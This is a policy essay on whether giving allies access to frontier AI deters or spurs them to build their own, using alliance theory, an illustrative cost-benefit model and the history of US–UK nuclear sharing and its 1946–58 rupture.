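# Does sharing frontier AI with allies stop them building their own, or push them to?

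## What does it mean to share frontier AI with an ally?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Which models qualify changes as the technology improves, so lawmakers who need a fixed threshold have used the amount of computation in training as a rough measure of capability. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 sets the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) places even Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada below it.

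As of December 2026, the leading American developers are Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2), OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) and Google (the Gemini series). Their main rivals are Chinese firms such as Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which publish the weights of prominent models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a think-tank index's finding that all fifty top-ranked models come from the United States and China, which also control about ninety per cent of the computing power for building and running such systems.

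American allies are therefore customers of the United States, which controls the technology and decides which allies may have it. Most of these allies are middle powers, meaning wealthy or influential states that host no frontier developer. Until recently, the developers, which are private companies, chose their own customers. But *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A month earlier, the administration had cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models altogether.

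### Why allies want it

Cyber defence is the most pressing reason. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with a reviewed security design and no deliberately planted way in. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute describes disabling the models' cyber safeguards and setting them to find a route through. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs. Ordinary users do not get the model with those safeguards disabled, so the test measures the model's capability rather than what the public can do with it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still concluded, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), that such progress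 changes the risks for every organisation.

The same skill can find software flaws for attackers to exploit and for defenders to patch. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a country whose enemies attack with frontier models, while its own defenders have nothing comparable, is like an underfunded office running old software. They add that most successful intrusions still rely on basic security failings, so the danger is more in the next few years than now. Leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies evidently take it seriously. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* reports that in June 2026 they discussed a status of "trusted partners", with stronger cyber defences as the stated benefit.

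Military use is harder to document than scientific use. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence institute RUSI, mentions reports that AI models supported the American operation to seize Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela, but doesn't say what the models did. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists two solved problems in the physics of black holes and a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, finished in thirty hours. Firms that write software or run services on these models also fall behind foreign competitors if they lose access, which would quickly hurt small trading economies.

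### Forms of access, from least to most

"Sharing" covers arrangements that leave an ally in very different positions.

| What the supplier shares | What the ally can do with it | Can the supplier take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access with safeguards | Use the model for most work, but not for tasks the developer blocks | Yes, within days |
| Hosted access with fewer safeguards, for vetted users | Search its own systems for flaws and do other sensitive work | Yes, user by user |
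| Early testing by a government institute | Learn what a model can do before release, and prepare | Future tests, yes; what the testers learned, no |
| Weights held on the ally's soil | Run and adapt the model itself | Hardly, though the supplier can refuse the next version |
| Training know-how | Build and improve models of its own | No |
| A joint project | Share the model, the skills and some of the decisions | Only by leaving, and the partners keep what they learned |

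With hosted access, the user sends requests to a model on the developer's computers and receives answers, but never gets a copy of the model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that the developer keeps control of the exchange and can charge for it or add safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) shows how selectively a developer can use that control. When a user of Fable 5 asked about certain risky topics, a weaker model answered instead, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and at first only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers could use it.

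OpenAI took a similar approach. In April, Axios reported in *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) that the company was starting to brief members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so that they could pass vetting and sign up for a more permissive cyber model. A vetted British agency might then have better access than most American firms, but it would be just as dependent on OpenAI, which could still switch the service off.

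Early testing lets an ally learn about a model but gives it very little use of it. American developers have let Britain's AI Security Institute examine models before release since its founding in 2023, but only voluntarily. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) recounts that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the institute until the American government had tested them. Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute. By 12 October Washington had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), so Britain lost and regained early access within about three weeks. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) had warned in July that shutting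 out allied institutes weakens the trust and shared evidence that governments would need in a common crisis.

Sharing a model's weights gives the ally more control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how a transfer might work: a licensed body in the ally's territory receives the model, adapts it to local needs and sells access within the country. Who holds the weights matters more than where they are stored. Germany still has hosted access if an American company runs its model in a Frankfurt data centre and has sole control of the weights. If a German body holds them, Washington cannot have them deleted by order, although the copy will become outdated while newer models stay in America. The supplier also takes on a new risk of theft. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that licensed bodies would need extremely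 strong information security, as well as protection against misuse.

Training know-how is what engineers learn by building large models, such as which data to use and what to do when a run on many thousands of chips goes wrong. Woodward and Rogoyski count it among the things that money alone cannot buy. Engineers carry much of it in their heads, so a supplier cannot take it back after teaching it to an ally's engineers.

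A joint project would combine most of the above. Under the 2025 proposal for licensed bodies, the United States and its allies would also jointly acquire a computing cluster and train a frontier model on it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* discusses a looser version, a "CERN for AI" named after the European physics laboratory, in which countries raise their contributions step by step as others do the same. It expresses doubt that existing plans have settled who would govern such a body, and concern about what an oppressive government could do with a monopoly.

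### Two rival claims

One view is that access removes the need to build. An ally that can rent the best model has little reason to spend billions on a worse one that its own companies have little reason to buy. The United States Studies Centre (USSC) in Sydney argued this for Australia in mid-2026. It noted that France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have invested billions without matching the leading American or Chinese models, and urged the Australian government to bargain for priority access instead. It also warned the US government that keeping the technology to itself would raise doubts about America as a supplier and security partner. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) had earlier suggested offering access to shared AI in return for stricter regulation or limits on military development.

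The opposing view is that access leads allies to build their own AI, through two mechanisms that people often conflate. The first is dependence. The more hospitals, banks and ministries rely on a foreign model, the more a cutoff would hurt and the stronger the case for a domestic substitute, even if the supplier has behaved well so far. Woodward and Rogoyski think this pressure arises even among friends, because no assurance of supply is fully credible. The second mechanism is learning. Working with frontier models trains people to test, adapt and operate them, creates customers, and justifies data centres that a national programme could later use.

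These mechanisms belong to different forms of access. Hosted access makes an ally dependent but teaches it little about training a model, while shared know-how teaches it a lot and creates little dependence. So if we found that one form of sharing discouraged allies from building their own models, we could infer little about another. Losing access also differs from never having it, because only an ally that loses access has hospitals and banks that relied on it and now need a replacement. Woodward and Rogoyski's maxim that "coercion invites exit" is about withdrawing access, so someone who accepts it can still think that lasting sharing discourages allies from building their own models or that it encourages them.

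### What would count as evidence

The obvious way to measure how allies respond is to compare the programmes they start and the money they spend with the dates on which the supplier gave or refused access, but both measures can mislead. Governments announce more than they spend. They also use "sovereign AI" to mean AI models, computers or data that a state controls itself, though how much control this implies varies by speaker. In the index that Woodward and Rogoyski use, about 70% of the sovereign AI projects had at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. A new data centre is weak evidence that a state is trying to stop depending on the United States if it uses American chips under American export conditions.

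Timing can also mislead about whether an ally is reacting to American withholding. The European Union's InvestAI programme, which aims to mobilise 200 billion euros, dates from February 2025, so the cutoff of June 2026 cannot have caused it. But it came a month after the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that gave eighteen close allies preferential access and capped computing imports for most other countries, including some allies, so it could also be read as a reaction to that rule. If anything settles such cases, it is evidence of what the ally would have done anyway, such as plans that predate the American decision or the behaviour of a similar state that the decision did not affect.

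It also matters whether the question is about a government wanting a frontier system, starting to build one, or reaching the frontier. Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, expressed a mild form of this desire when he said the country should "build some agency" in AI. Starting takes money and staff. RUSI describes a British coalition, including the arms makers BAE Systems and Babcock, that is somewhere between wanting and starting, because it has announced plans to design a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski find no state outside the United States and China on a credible path to the frontier.

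Arguments go wrong when they treat evidence of one of these outcomes as evidence of another. No ally has reached the frontier, but this doesn't show that sharing worked if none could have afforded to try. Nor is an angry speech after a cutoff evidence that withholding access leads allies to build rival models. Access may even make an ally less eager to build its own models but more likely to succeed if it tries, because it gains relevant skills.

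### Why nuclear weapons are the usual comparison

American policy on allies' access to frontier AI is too new to have a long record of results, but nuclear policy has one. From the 1940s onward the United States held a technology its allies wanted, helped some of them and refused others, and some built weapons anyway. Both technologies also came out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and could do harm on a very large scale. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear past. She argues that the comparison supplies concepts and warnings, and can be useful even where the two technologies differ, provided nobody expects a policy to transfer intact.

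Frontier AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that matter a good deal for sharing. Governments built the first bombs, but private companies build frontier models, so an ally has to trust both a company and the state that can give it orders. Frontier models also earn money from customers, which bombs don't. An ally may therefore start an AI programme for economic growth, with no fear of being abandoned, so the programme is weaker evidence of distrust than a bomb programme would be. Unlike warheads, model weights can be copied at almost no cost. A state that tests a working bomb has a deterrent that lasts for decades with upkeep, whereas a state that reaches the AI frontier has to reach it again with the next generation of models.

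A supplier can also cut off hosted AI by administrative order, and an ally that uses it every working day would immediately find out that it could not rely on the supplier. In the nuclear cases, recipients keep weapon designs once they have them, and a promise of protection is only really tested in a war. Allies therefore probably fear losing access to AI more than the nuclear cases would suggest.

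Even where the nuclear comparison holds, the historical evidence is limited. Drawing on the works she reviewed, Hatz cautions that there are no direct counterfactuals and that the early nuclear age happened only once. Few American allies came close to building a nuclear bomb, and each had its own reasons.

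## Why would an ally that has access still build its own?

An ally that could count on the best American model indefinitely would gain little by building a worse one. An ally that builds anyway either doubts that its access will last or wants something that access cannot give it, such as its own AI industry. Weaker states in military alliances have long had similar doubts about promises of protection, which no court can enforce. Alliance theorists have worked out when those doubts grow and what a state can do about them.

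### Abandonment and entrapment

The standard account is the political scientist Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), which credits its two main concepts, abandonment and entrapment, to Michael Mandelbaum's 1981 book *The Nuclear Revolution*. A state is abandoned when its ally fails to give support that the state counted on. At worst the ally joins the enemy, but it may also cancel the treaty, break a promise made under it, or stay out of a crisis in which the state expected help. A state is entrapped when its ally drags it into a conflict over interests that the state does not share, or shares only in part. The state goes along because losing the alliance would be worse.

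In Snyder's model, states first ally because none of them can risk standing alone against a coalition. Each member must then decide how firmly to commit itself and how far to back its partner in a particular quarrel. Strong support reassures the partner, so it has less reason to look elsewhere. But a partner that is sure of support can be stubborn with its enemies, and the supporter can no longer restrain it by threatening to stay out. Weak support keeps the partner cautious but makes it wonder whether the alliance is worth having. Reducing the risk of losing the partner therefore tends to raise the risk of being drawn into its quarrels, and vice versa.

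Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary before the First World War, faced this problem. He understood that Britain's closer partnership with France and Russia was making Germany feel encircled, but he could do little to calm Germany because he feared that France and Russia would desert Britain if he tried.

Which fear is stronger depends above all on how much each state needs the alliance. A state needs it more if it is weak compared with its enemy, if a clash looks likely, and if no other partner could give the same help. Such a state fears abandonment and will accept a lot to avoid it. France needed Russia more than Russia needed France, so it strengthened that alliance by promising more itself. Britain needed France more than France needed Britain, so France got a firmer promise from Britain. Snyder also counts a state's interest in keeping its partner out of enemy hands as an indirect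 form of dependence. During the Cold War the United States could have defended itself without European armies, but it could not let the Soviet Union take Western Europe. Snyder thought this made the dilemma milder than in 1914.

Shared interests reduce the fears of both abandonment and entrapment, since a state will readily defend what it values itself and won't feel trapped when it does. An explicit treaty reduces the fear of abandonment in the situations it names, while a vague one leaves the weaker ally uncertain and gives the stronger state more control over it. Leppo argues in *Crafting Commitment* that governments adjust these effects deliberately by choosing how precisely a treaty defines the events that trigger it and how closely the armed forces integrate. A partner that has let an ally down looks more likely to do so again, and one with a record of recklessness looks more likely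 to start a war that others have to join.

### What the ally fears

For an ally with hosted access, abandonment means being cut off, and by Snyder's measures it has good reason to worry about that. It needs the supplier far more than the supplier needs it as a customer, and few other states could supply anything comparable. Its access rests largely on company contracts and administrative decisions, which are less explicit than a defence treaty about what happens in a crisis. The supplier's past behaviour has also been a reason to worry since the brief shutoff in June 2026. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, argues that the shutoff increased Europe's desire for AI sovereignty.

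An ally that remains a customer can do little to protect itself from a cutoff. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses using the two models through the big cloud platforms lost them when everyone else did, because the legal duty fell on the developer. Buying the same model from a second cloud company would not have helped. They add that attackers keep near-frontier capability whatever the supplier decides, so a cutoff weakens only the ally's defenders.

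The ally does have some leverage, because it could turn to openly published Chinese models, and Washington would rather its allies did not run their hospitals and ministries on them. An American government that cared about this would hesitate to cut allies off. But the leverage works only if the ally is willing to switch, and a government that fears Chinese espionage may not be able to make that threat convincingly.

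Entrapment is more likely to involve policy than war. The United States could make access conditional on an ally's joining its export controls against China, buying American chips, or relaxing its rules on technology companies. Woodward and Rogoyski call access an instrument of "alignment diplomacy", meaning a way to bring other states' policies into line. Before NATO's July 2026 summit in Ankara, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Washington was deciding which allies could use the most cyber-capable models. The more an ally depends on such a model, the harder it will be for that ally to refuse a condition.

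Peh, Park and Paik (2026), in *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma*, argue that weak allies can intensely fear both abandonment and entrapment, because they can neither control the stronger state nor escape the results of what it does. Textbooks often say that weak allies fear abandonment and strong ones fear entrapment. In the late 1950s, Japan hosted American bases that could have drawn it into a war with China or the Soviet Union, and its treaty gave it no means to influence American decisions. Peh and colleagues also examine three crises over North Korea's nuclear programme between 1993 and 2018, and find that South Korea consulted Washington, sought help from other countries and dealt with North Korea directly while trying to preserve the alliance.

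An ally worried about its access to AI can similarly press for better terms or join with other customers. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers acting together could preserve some freedom of choice. So a joint European or Asian project may be a way to bargain within the alliance, and doesn't necessarily mean the participating countries want to leave it.

Still, an ally with its own frontier model would worry less about both losing access and having to accept unwelcome conditions. Bargaining within the alliance can't reduce both risks, because moving closer to the supplier makes a cutoff less likely but unwelcome conditions more likely, and moving away does the reverse. The ally would escape this trade-off, but would have to pay for its own model.

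### What the supplier fears

Sharing also exposes the supplier to risks, including leaked weights, misuse and being drawn into an ally's quarrels. If an ally used a hosted American model to break into a Russian electricity company, the attack would run on American computers, and Russia might well retaliate against the United States.

*The Deterrence-Versus-Restraint Dilemma in Extended Deterrence* describes the same difficulty for a state that protects another. If the protector's commitment is too strong, the protected state may feel safe enough to behave irresponsibly, and if it is too weak, an enemy may feel free to press its demands. With hosted access, the supplier can restrain the ally by blocking some uses and threatening to withdraw the rest. But the ally fears that withdrawal, and the supplier cannot keep the option to withdraw access and also convince the ally that it will never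 use it.

A joint project would reduce the ally's fear by giving it a vote. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* warns that the American government might then face gridlock or be outvoted, in addition to the security risks. It also says that including allies could help, because rivals may fear a purely American project more and feel driven to use coercion. Grey's experience suggests the opposite, since Germany saw a closer alliance as a threat. I expect the effect on a rival to depend on whether it could see that the allies were able to stop the United States from using the system against it.

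### Does entrapment really happen?

Several scholars doubt that alliances often draw their members into conflicts, at least in the case of the United States. In *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, Michael Beckley (2015) examined every American military conflict since 1948, a 65-year period in which the country had more than 60 formal allies. He found only five in which alliance commitments even appeared to have drawn it in: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. Each had other important causes or limits. He also found at least four cases in which alliances kept the United States from escalating, and another seven in which it broke a commitment, restrained an ally, or both.

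The political scientist Tongfi Kim similarly argued in 2011 that states rarely let an alliance trap them because they choose its terms carefully. Kim's *The Supply Side of Security* treats alliances as contracts whose terms depend partly on how many countries can supply security. A supplier with few competitors could therefore more easily insist on escape clauses. Peh and colleagues cite Kim's point that strong states may seem preoccupied with entrapment only because they have little reason to fear abandonment.

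Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. Snyder's concept of entrapment covers any conflict over interests that a state shares only partially. *High, Dry and Allied* (Rubin, 2026) uses a narrower one, in which an ally pursues a reckless war because it counts on support. In *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?*, Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2021) reviewed the research and found no American war in which a commitment had emboldened an ally in this way. But they did find that concern for America's reputation, or its adoption of allies' interests as its own, contributed to the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Libya. Some of that would count as entrapment under Snyder's definition.

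In reply, *How to entrap your protector* argues that the Ottoman Empire deliberately drew Britain into the Crimean War after the crisis of 1853. It predicts that this strategy will succeed when the weaker state's allegiance matters in a contest between great powers, and when an informal arrangement leaves no clear point at which support must end. The Strategist's *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict* cites the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958. Washington had kept its commitment vague to stay out of a war started by Taiwan, and the crisis exposed the limits of that vagueness.

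One war from the 1850s does not overturn Beckley's count, which covers a different country and century. But the two conditions that war illustrates fit AI access rather well. Allies' loyalty matters in the contest with China, and no treaty defines the limits of American responsibility for how an ally uses a model. So I think the supplier's fear of entrapment is more reasonable in AI than the American war record suggests. Its fears of leaks and misuse don't depend on that record.

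The sceptics' evidence should also worry allies. According to Beckley, Washington has avoided unwanted wars partly by putting loopholes in treaties and shirking burdensome commitments. An ally denied help through such a loophole would call that abandonment. Beckley also notes that American policymakers often promoted interventions and cajoled reluctant allies into joining, which is the entrapment a weaker state fears. So entrapment may be rare for the supplier because it can refuse, while an ally without its own model has much less power to do so.

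### When building pays

Snyder's theory indicates which way each pressure pushes but not how strongly, and a rough calculation shows how the pressures combine. Let C be the cost of trying to build a frontier system, and s the chance that the attempt succeeds. Let p be the chance that the ally will be without the supplier's models during the period it is planning for, and L its loss if that happens. B covers other benefits of building, such as a domestic industry, prestige, and bargaining power. An ally that compares expected benefits with costs builds if:

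s·p·L + B > C

The loss L is multiplied by p because it may never happen, and by s because a failed project would not prevent it. The figures below, in billions of dollars, are invented only to show how the parts interact. In every row C is 500 and B is zero.

| The ally's position | s | p | L | s·p·L | Does it build? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never given access | 0.3 | 1 | 1,500 | 450 | No |
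| Reliable access | 0.3 | 0.05 | 3,000 | 45 | No |
| Unreliable access after dependence has grown | 0.3 | 0.6 | 3,000 | 540 | Yes |
| Never given access, but given know-how | 0.4 | 1 | 1,500 | 600 | Yes |

An ally that never had access will certainly go without frontier AI unless it builds its own, but a 30% chance of success is not quite worth the price. Losing access would hurt an ally twice as much as never having had it, because its firms and ministries have reorganised their work around the model. An ally with access still has almost no reason to build if it thinks a cutoff is very unlikely, but if it thinks a cutoff is more likely than not, it has more reason to build than if it had never had access.

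Access thus lowers p but raises L. Since L doubles in this example, access weakens the case for building only if it brings p below 0.5. The ally starts to build when p exceeds C/(s·L), which is about 0.56. A supplier that wanted to discourage building would therefore do better to refuse access from the start than to grant it, let dependence grow, and then become unpredictable.

Sharing know-how raises s from 0.3 to 0.4, which is enough to make the ally without access build. For the ally with reliable access, it raises the value of an attempt only from 45 to 60, but it also lowers the chance of a cutoff at which that ally would build from 56% to about 42%. A supplier can therefore teach an ally's engineers quite safely while the ally trusts it, but the engineers will still have their skills if that trust later fails.

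Several of the assumptions are crude. The calculation assumes that an ally that succeeds in building its own model replaces everything it would lose, but that model would probably be worse than the American one. If it replaced only 70% of the loss, the value of building in the third row would fall from 540 to 378, and the ally would not build. L would also be smaller for an ally that could fall back on another supplier. And some allies cannot fund C, however much they might gain.

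Other assumptions may understate how attractive building is to a government. A cautious government may pay far more than 45 to avoid a 5% chance of a disaster. The economic model in *Sovereign AI* (2025) includes a term for risk sensitivity and lets a planner buy different amounts of independence. In it, control over AI models depends on both data and computing infrastructure, so spending on one while the other lags would have little effect on s.

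The ally's decision may also change p. A supplier that learns of a rival programme could cut access in retaliation, or offer better terms to stop it. If the supplier would offer better terms, an ally might start a programme that it would happily give up, and those terms would be part of B.

Better AI could make an ally more or less likely to build its own. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) predicts that as AI grows more capable, national AI will become more desirable and dependence more dangerous, but it also expects some nations to rely on allies' AI instead. In the calculation above, better models raise L for everyone, but they may also raise C and lower s, because the ally then has to build a more capable model to reach the frontier.

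### What the theory predicts

If this account is right, the nuclear, computing and AI cases should show certain patterns:

1. An ally that loses access after coming to rely on it should do more to build than a similar ally that never had it. Equal reactions would suggest that dependence matters less than the theory implies.
2. Programmes should start or speed up when the supplier breaks a commitment, and slow down when it makes a more credible one. If a programme keeps the same pace through both, fear of abandonment is probably not driving it.
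3. Know-how should help most where an ally already doubts its supply, and should rarely start a programme where supply is secure. The theory would be in trouble if know-how by itself regularly led distrustful allies to stop building.
4. Intrusive conditions should encourage building even when supply never stops. Leaders in such cases should talk, in private as well as in public, about freedom to act without the supplier's consent.
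5. Allies with little chance of success should look for other suppliers, partners or better terms, however badly the supplier treats them.
6. As an ally's programme gets closer to success, the supplier should become more willing to share. If it does, we should be careful about crediting access with preventing a programme that had in fact produced the access.

Testing the first two requires some idea of when and why leaders decided. For example, a programme that began after a generous agreement may reflect distrust that the agreement failed to remove. Private papers are better evidence of this than speeches, but historians have many more of them for nuclear weapons than for AI.

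The theory also leaves out much of what happens inside a country. Snyder deals with domestic politics in one footnote, where he says he treats states as single rational actors for simplicity. But a government may want a national model because great powers are supposed to have one. Companies may want the contracts, and scientists may lobby for a project that would make their careers. Someone can also have both security and commercial reasons. After the June cutoff, Saran (2026), in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, argued both that Britain could not rely on its allies and that it should fix funding for start-ups.

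All of these motives count towards B, and they matter most when the decision is already close. In the invented example, an ally that never had access would build if B exceeded 50, a tenth of the cost, but an ally with reliable access would build only if B exceeded 455. If an ally builds despite dependable supply and few conditions, the benefits to prestige, industry or politics must justify nearly the whole cost of the programme.

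B can be made to fit any result. If an ally builds when it wasn't expected to, a historian can always say it wanted prestige. That claim needs separate evidence, such as a programme that began before the supplier gave the ally any cause for complaint, or records of who pressed for it. The records need careful reading too, because scientists and companies that want a national project have a reason to tell ministers that the foreign supplier is unreliable. A cabinet paper full of warnings about abandonment may partly reflect the interests of whoever wrote it.

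## What did Britain do when America stopped sharing nuclear secrets, and when it started again?

The United States worked with Britain on the atomic bomb from 1943 to 1945, refused it almost all help from 1946, and began sharing again in 1958. No other ally went through both policies so completely, so Britain is the closest case in nuclear history to a before-and-after test. The test is imperfect because, between 1946 and 1958, the Soviet Union got the bomb, NATO was founded, and hydrogen bombs proved far more powerful than the first atomic weapons. But the British government has released many of its cabinet papers, so historians can compare what ministers argued in private with what they told Parliament.

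### A partnership that rested on secret promises

British scientists had an early lead. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at Birmingham University, worked out that a bomb would need far less uranium than people had assumed, as long as someone could enrich it. A government committee judged the bomb feasible in July 1941. A year later, according to the British Academy's *Chronology* of cabinet decisions, the minister in charge, Sir John Anderson, advised Winston Churchill to move the design work and its staff to the United States because the project was so large and expensive.

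Churchill and President Roosevelt agreed at Quebec in August 1943 that neither country would use the bomb against the other, use it against anyone else without the other's consent, or pass information to third parties unless both agreed. They reasoned in the agreement's preamble that building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste resources in wartime (*Quebec Agreement*, 1943, reproduced by the Atomic Archive). Arneson, the State Department's atomic adviser, later explained that scientists working on the same problem could exchange everything, but exchanges about designing and running large plants needed approval case by case (*Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*).

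So sharing replaced building at home, at least for a while. Britain ended the war with no large nuclear plants, although fear of German bombing and lack of money would probably have held back construction anyway. It also had scientists who had helped design the bomb at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory.

Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in September 1944 that full military and commercial collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat until both governments chose to end it. In November 1945 their successors, Harry Truman and Clement Attlee, signed a further promise with Canada of "full and effective cooperation". The two governments soon disagreed about what that meant. According to Arneson, Attlee argued that Britain was entitled to help in restarting its own work because it had voluntarily given that work up during the war. Truman answered that the promise covered only basic science,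 and that nobody had told him when he signed it that it might include designs for a plutonium reactor.

The Americans had other reasons for refusing. They were negotiating at the United Nations for international control of atomic energy, and the UN Charter might have required them to register any new agreement with Britain, which could have upset the talks. They also disliked the idea of a plutonium reactor in a country so exposed to attack. Britain had by then announced that it would build such reactors, so its independent plans were partly a cause of the American refusal as well as a response to it.

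Congress ended nuclear sharing by law. Senator Brien McMahon's bill on atomic energy originally allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. But by the time Truman signed it in August 1946, as Brown recounts in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, anyone who passed on "restricted data", civilian or military, could face the death penalty. Churchill later said McMahon had told him there would have been no such act if the senators had seen the Quebec Agreement.

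The British had an assurance from two presidents, but it lasted less than a year after the war ended. A legislature could likewise override the contracts and executive decisions that give allies access to frontier AI models, because it had no part in making them.

### Would Britain have built a bomb anyway?

Britain took its first steps towards a bomb before the McMahon Act, which is evidence against the simple explanation that the Act caused the British bomb. In August 1945, three weeks after Hiroshima, Attlee told GEN 75, his secret cabinet committee on atomic energy, that the answer to an atomic bomb on London was an atomic bomb on another great city. In November Churchill, by then leader of the opposition, told Parliament he took it as agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs, and nobody challenged him. On 18 December, a month after Truman had signed the promise of full cooperation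 and eight months before the Act, GEN 75 approved a reactor at Windscale in north-west England to produce plutonium.

Ordering a plutonium reactor isn't quite the same as deciding to build a weapon, though. The government described the reactor's purpose as research and eventual industrial or military use. Attlee may also have expected an American refusal by then. He had been pressing Truman for cooperation since August and, according to the Foreign Office history *What's the Context?* (2022), had received little more than soothing replies. If he ordered the reactor because he expected a refusal, he was still reacting to America, even though the refusal came later.

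The harder arguments came after the Act. At a meeting in October 1946 Hugh Dalton, the chancellor, and Stafford Cripps, the trade minister, objected that Britain, still recovering economically, could not afford a uranium enrichment plant costing £30–40 million over five years. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, insisted on having a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it", and he prevailed. Those words are not in the official minutes. In the British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate*, the historian Peter Hennessy traces them to Michael Perrin, a scientific adviser who recalled them on television in 1982. On 8 January 1947 Attlee and five other ministers, without Dalton or Cripps, authorised work on the weapon itself.

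Their motives were mixed. Ministers feared the Soviet Union, wanted the industrial benefits of nuclear research, and resented American attempts to tell Britain where to put its plants. They also had no promise of American protection, since NATO would not be founded for more than two years. Gowing, in the official history *Independence and Deterrence*, concluded that Britain could be sure of an atomic deterrent only if it made one. This fear of abandonment concerned American protection as much as American secrets, so restoring the flow of information would not have removed it.

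Prestige mattered too, but perhaps less than Bevin's remark about the flag suggests. Michael Quinlan, a former defence official who commented on the papers for the British Academy, found hardly any trace, at any date, of the idea that a great nation should never ultimately trust anyone else. Influence in Washington was a more common argument. Attlee wrote to Bevin in November 1946 that they should not let the Americans think Britain could not manage without them. But he wanted American collaboration, and kept seeking it after the decision.

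Britain would very probably have produced plutonium, and probably a bomb, whatever Congress did. The McMahon Act mainly affected the argument inside the cabinet. Dalton and Cripps could have said there was a cheaper way to be safe if Washington had offered Britain a share of American bombs in 1946, but it made no such offer.

### Uranium, a spy and two kinds of bomb

Britain still had uranium ore that the Americans needed. From July 1946 the two countries divided new ore equally, and according to Arneson, stocks piled up in Britain well beyond its needs while the larger American programme ran short. In January 1948 they made a limited bargain known as the *Modus Vivendi*. The United States got all the ore from the Belgian Congo for two years, and part of the British stockpile if that was not enough. Britain got information in nine areas, including health and safety, the detection of distant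 nuclear explosions and the design of some reactors.

The bargain also replaced the Quebec Agreement, ending Britain's right to be consulted before the United States used a bomb. Britain had formally exercised that right in July 1945, when it consented to the bombing of Japan, and it was Britain's only formal say in American nuclear decisions. Arneson acknowledges that even after Britain gave this up, Washington passed on less information than the British wanted, because of the 1946 Act.

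After the first Soviet test in August 1949, the three wartime partners discussed more ambitious cooperation. Under one plan, which the American defence department supported, Britain would send its plutonium to the United States to be made into weapons, which might have absorbed much of the British programme into an American one. But in February 1950 the British authorities charged Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos with the British team, with passing nuclear secrets to the Soviet Union. Congress was now even less likely to relax the law for Britain, and the talks came to nothing. Cooperation on intelligence largely survived. An AI supplier faces the same risk if it lets an ally hold model weights, because one person at the partner's laboratory can do enough damage to end the sharing for everyone there.

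Britain tested its first atomic bomb off north-west Australia on 3 October 1952, less than six years after deciding to build one in January 1947. This brought it to where the United States had been in 1945, but on 1 November the United States tested its first hydrogen bomb, with a yield of 10.4 megatons, about 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Britain also produced atomic bombs slowly and had only ten by 1955.

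Withholding had therefore made the project slower and more expensive without stopping it. British scientists could rebuild much of what they had learned on the wartime project. Hosted AI is different because an ally with only hosted access would have no such people to call home after a cutoff. It would also have fewer suppliers for the materials it needed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* contrasts controlled nuclear items, which each have six or more manufacturers, with many steps in the AI supply chain, which have only one to three companies.

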